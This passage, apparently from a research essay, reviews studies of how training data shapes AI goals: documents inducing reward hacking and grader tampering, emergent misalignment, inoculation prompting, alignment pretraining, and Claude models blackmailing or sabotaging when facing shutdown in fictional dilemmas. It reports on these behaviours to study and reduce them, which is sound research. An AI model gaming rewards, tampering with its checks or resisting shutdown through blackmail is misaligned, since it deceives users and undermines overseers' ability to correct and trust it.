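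Success rates would not normally reveal either problem, because an agent can finish the task whether it overwrites the original file or makes a copy first. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Fu and colleagues report which their agents did.

The danger is probably smaller for agents built on language models, which were trained on plenty of advice about making backups and asking before deleting a colleague's work. Liu et al. and Fu et al. left their models unchanged and only added tutorials for the agent to consult, so the agent could still draw on that advice. FDM-1 did not start from a language model. Its training included some transcripts, but most of the actions it learned from had no words before them, so it depends more on what people do on screen.

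Recordings of real work would include many of the mistakes, pauses and checks that tutorials leave out, but fewer of the requests for permission. Tutorial presenters use their own accounts and have nobody to ask, and people at work often ask a colleague in person, which a screen recording doesn't capture.

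## Language models trained on examples of exploits

Researchers have rarely varied only the videos an agent learns from and then measured what goals it pursues, but they have done this with text. Many of these experiments concern reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the task-setter did not intend. For example, a language model might write a program that recognises the visible tests and returns the expected answers without solving the problem. A speedrunner's use of a glitch is similar, except that some speedrun categories allow glitches.

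Text is an imperfect substitute for video. A language model has read a lot about cheating before these experiments begin, so an example of a hack can change its behavior elsewhere through what it already associates with cheats. A game agent trained only on images and button presses has no such associations, so it could copy a glitch without becoming more likely to lie, but it also couldn't understand a label permitting glitches. The results should apply best to agents built on language models, such as those that consult software tutorials. The researchers also created most of the skewed text themselves, so they measured the effects a skew can have, not how large the skew is online.

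### Descriptions without demonstrations

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model has to see examples of reward hacking to learn it. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents about a fictional Claude, one in which Claude always reward hacks when it can and one in which it never does. Neither set contained a demonstration of a hack. The researchers then trained several models further on one set or the other and gave them tasks that invited cheating, such as writing a glowing review of a phone with reported faults.

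| Documents | Reward hacking, XL model | Reward hacking, Haiku model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude always reward hacks | 9.1% | 7.2% |
| Claude never reward hacks | 3.5% | 2.9% |

Two of the other models did not fit this pattern. The measure was also loose, because an AI grader applied criteria such as whether a description was pretentious, which can be true of an honest model's description too. Tampering with the program that grades a coding task is more clearly misconduct. After brief training in how to format answers, the Haiku model trained on the pro-hacking documents attempted this in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the model trained on neither set of documents.

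Anthropic's more realistic post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, removed the worst effects. Tampering fell to zero or nearly zero. The increase in deception also disappeared, except in one version of the training, where 1.5% of responses still contained deceptive reasoning, compared with 0.1%. Milder hacking stayed slightly more common, though some of these differences could be due to chance.

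In another experiment, Hu and colleagues gave the models ordinary helpfulness training, after which all of them rarely reasoned about maximising reward. When the researchers then rewarded hacking, every model hacked more, but those trained on the pro-hacking documents reasoned about reward far more often than the others. The helpfulness training had apparently hidden the documents' influence without removing it.

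These documents contained claims about the world as well as about Claude's aims. According to the pro-hacking set, Anthropic's training environments were easy to exploit, and hacking was always the most efficient way to earn reward. A model might therefore hack more because it values reward, because it expects hacking to work, or because it has learned that Claude is the kind of system that hacks. Training on documents that contain only one of these claims would help separate the explanations. The amount and placement of the pro-hacking text were also unnatural, with about 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in a single block at the end of training.

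### Changing the share of text about AI

Writing about AI is also a selected record, because a machine that turns on its makers makes a better story than one that does routine work. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether the balance of good and bad portrayals matters. They compared four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens of text. One was trained on ordinary web text and another on text with most mentions of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, which showed AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and behaving well for the other.

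The researchers then asked each model 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. The misaligned action would help an AI system pursue any of many different aims, for example by letting it avoid shutdown or gain resources. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, but not those in the other 1,503.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered | Misaligned choices, situations not covered |
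|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most mentions of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would produce 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% is weak evidence that the bad examples gave the model worse aims. The model might just have become less able to tell the options apart. Those examples also made no difference in situations they did not cover. The effect of the good examples is much more convincing, because it was almost as large in new situations. Removing text about AI also helped, which suggests ordinary web text pushes models towards the misaligned choice.

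The good examples had far more influence than their share of the data would suggest. The filter for mentions of AI flagged 9.3% of the ordinary pretraining text. If a model averaged over everything it had read about AI, an extra 1% of well-behaved examples would have lowered the 45% to about 41%. It fell to 9%, probably because every invented document showed a system facing a dilemma, while most text that mentions AI does not. A small amount of footage might likewise have a large effect if it shows the rare moments when two goals require different actions. In CoinRun, moving the coin in just 2% of levels changed what most agents pursued, although those agents learned from a reward rather than from footage.

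Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still made the misaligned choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model also trained on text about well-behaved AI. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early training on text about bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target, though they also found that some ways of adding such text left a lasting increase in misalignment.

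Developers could use this method without restarting training, because adding the good examples only during the last tenth of training produced most of the benefit. Average scores on seven common tests of ability fell by at most four percentage points.

### Harmless exploits and wider misconduct

School of Reward Hacks, a dataset that Taylor, Chua and colleagues introduced in 2025, contains demonstrations of reward hacking. The tasks are harmless, but models trained on them also start to misbehave in other ways, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues had earlier found it in models trained to write insecure code. Those models became more likely to express hostility to humans.

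Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) repeated the reward-hacking experiment with GPT-4.1 in *Inoculation Prompting*. They asked the trained model eight open-ended questions, 100 times each, and had another model score the answers for alignment from 0 to 100. Answers below 50 counted as misaligned. The model trained on hacks gave a noticeable number of misaligned answers, but one trained on very similar examples without hacks did not. This suggests that the hacks, rather than the topics or the extra training, are the likely cause.

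Training examples can cause misalignment without involving cheating. Tan and colleagues trained a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it too gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Training on popular tastes had no such effect. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model associates the odd answers with ill intent and moves away from its usual character. This could matter for agents that learn from posted videos, since people post strange behaviour more often than ordinary behaviour. But an agent would need to have learned what strange behaviour implies about a person, and one trained only on gameplay probably hasn't.

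### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

A model's wider behaviour also depends on what it is told about the examples. In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model in each training example to produce the unwanted behaviour, then leave that instruction out when people use the model. Tan and colleagues and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) published the method at about the same time, in separate papers with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*.

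Tan and colleagues' simplest test used maths answers, half in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary training on them, GPT-4.1 answered new questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. The researchers then added "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish examples only. Without that instruction, a model trained on the edited data reliably answered in French. The data contained as much Spanish as before, but the model had learned to use it on request.

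For the reward-hacking examples, researchers used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". This made misaligned answers to unrelated questions much rarer, but the model still hacked tasks like those in its training.

Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the examples less surprising to the model. Training penalises a model by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the example. Suppose a model produces a hack 1% of the time unprompted, but 90% when asked. The penalty is 4.6 without the instruction and 0.1 with it, so training with the instruction should change the model's general behaviour much less.

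Wichers and colleagues found some support for this account. In four of their five test cases, instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training tended to suppress it better afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, none of their instructions made the untrained model hack, but several still prevented it from learning to, so surprise can't be the whole explanation.

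The researchers trained that model, Qwen 2 7B, on programming answers that all cheated on the visible test. With two of the four instructions they tried, it wrote more correct solutions after training than before, presumably because the cheating answers still taught it to follow requests and write valid code. All four instructions worked better than training normally and then asking for a general solution. Instructions unrelated to cheating did much worse, so the benefit did not come merely from changing the wording between training and use.

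Wichers and colleagues also tested selection bias directly. They filtered a set of restaurant reviews so that those mentioning ambience always had high ratings and the rest always had low ones. A model trained to predict the ratings learned this false rule and did badly on reviews where the pattern was reversed. They then tried adding an instruction during training to rate reviews mentioning ambience more highly, and the best wording recovered most of the lost accuracy. Instructions that named the wrong feature, such as food, helped much less. A developer who knows how the data are skewed may therefore be able to correct for it by adding a sentence to the training instructions, without finding the missing examples.

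The method can be fragile. In a test of flattery, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better when it began with "Behave" than with "Respond". Tan and colleagues found that other instructions about writing code could bring back the wider misconduct in a model trained on insecure code. Mislabelling good examples seems less dangerous, since Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of performance when they added the instructions to clean data. However, in one setting the model became worse at following instructions in general.

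Both teams trained their models on fixed examples, but *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) reports a similar result for reinforcement learning, in which researchers rewarded a model for using hacks they had already told it about. Adding a single line that presented reward hacking as acceptable reduced the final misalignment by 75–90%, even though the model still hacked more than 99% of the time. The model behaved nearly the same way during training, but what else it learned depended on whether the context presented hacking as acceptable.

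### What a label could do for a speedrun

A caption such as "speedrun, glitches allowed" could work the same way. An agent that saw the caption on every speedrun could learn to use glitches when someone asks for a speedrun and to play normally otherwise. The developer could then keep the footage, which also contains a lot of skilful play.

Missed labels would be a problem. In the earlier example of 100 casual trips through a door and 300 speedrun trips through a wall, an exact imitator without labels goes through the wall 75% of the time. If every speedrun has a label, the imitator always uses the door when the label is absent. If a tenth of the speedruns lack labels, 30 of the 130 unlabelled trips go through the wall, so the imitator goes through the wall in 23% of its unlabelled runs.

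The agent would also have to understand the caption. Tan and colleagues taught a model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish, then found that "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish. The same approach worked less well for Alice, who wrote in capitals. A speedrunning term such as "any%" may therefore have little effect on an agent that doesn't know what it means, unless the term appears on enough videos for the agent to learn its meaning.

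Nobody seems to have published a direct test with video. Such a test would need an agent that accepts text, which rules out NitroGen. Researchers would train three copies of the agent on identical footage, one with accurate captions, one with irrelevant captions, and one with no captions. They would have to hide speedrun timers, because the agents could otherwise use them to tell speedruns from ordinary play.

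They would then run every copy, without captions, in new levels where the wall leads straight to the exit and the door leads past something the player wants. They would also ask each copy for a speedrun, to see whether an agent that used the door could still perform the glitch. Without that check, a label that only stopped the agent from learning the trick would look like a success. Finally, they could test whether agents that had learned glitches also became worse companions, for example by abandoning a teammate in a level with no glitch. Such behavior would be the closest equivalent to the wider misconduct in language models.

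### Good examples that carry over

Older Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas, such as when a company planned to shut them down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations. This lowered its misconduct rate on a test of such dilemmas only from 22% to 15%.

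Training on examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons lowered the rate to about 3%, or to about 1% with nearly three times as much text. But these examples closely resembled the test, and the researchers found that training on such examples did not reduce misconduct on separate audits.

A different dataset of 3 million tokens worked as well as the 85-million-token set of dilemmas. In the smaller dataset, a user faces an ethical problem and the assistant gives advice, so the assistant never has to resist a temptation itself. Training on it also produced the best overall result on an audit of other kinds of misconduct. The results depended heavily on the quality of the advice. The misconduct rate was 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

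Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fiction about admirable AI systems. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The researchers suspect that models fall back on science fiction's portrayal of AI when their safety training doesn't cover a situation.

Silent footage of good behaviour resembles the least successful dataset in these experiments, because it shows the right action without the reason for it. A car trained on clips of careful drivers might slow down beside the playgrounds in those clips without learning to slow down wherever a child could run out. Narration could supply some of the reasons. The experiments used only language models, so they did not test whether narration would help an agent that steers or presses buttons.

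Anthropic researchers don't expect such training to carry over reliably. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote in December that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The results in *Teaching Claude Why* are compatible with this, since the obvious dataset largely failed and the successful ones came after many attempts. Kutasov and colleagues also don't think their methods would stop a model from learning to hack in training that rewards hacking.

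### What the models do and what they want

These experiments measured only what models do, and a model that hacks more often may want a high score or may be playing the part of an AI system that cheats. Some evidence favours the second explanation. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a fictional dilemma when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. A stable desire to avoid shutdown or win at any cost should not depend so much on a name.

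The reasoning that models write down doesn't show conclusively whether they have come to want reward, either. Hu and colleagues found many more statements about maximising reward after training on pro-hacking documents. A model that had come to want reward would write such statements, but so would a model that was continuing in the style of those documents. In their smallest model, some apparent cases were the model reciting facts from the documents instead of reasoning about the task.

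Researchers could separate these explanations by telling a model exactly how each answer will be scored and varying whether the exploit or honest work scores higher. A model that has learned to seek high scores should use the exploit only when it scores higher. One that has learned to act like a cheat should sometimes use it even when honest work scores higher, and one that has learned to do what the user asked should avoid it in both cases.
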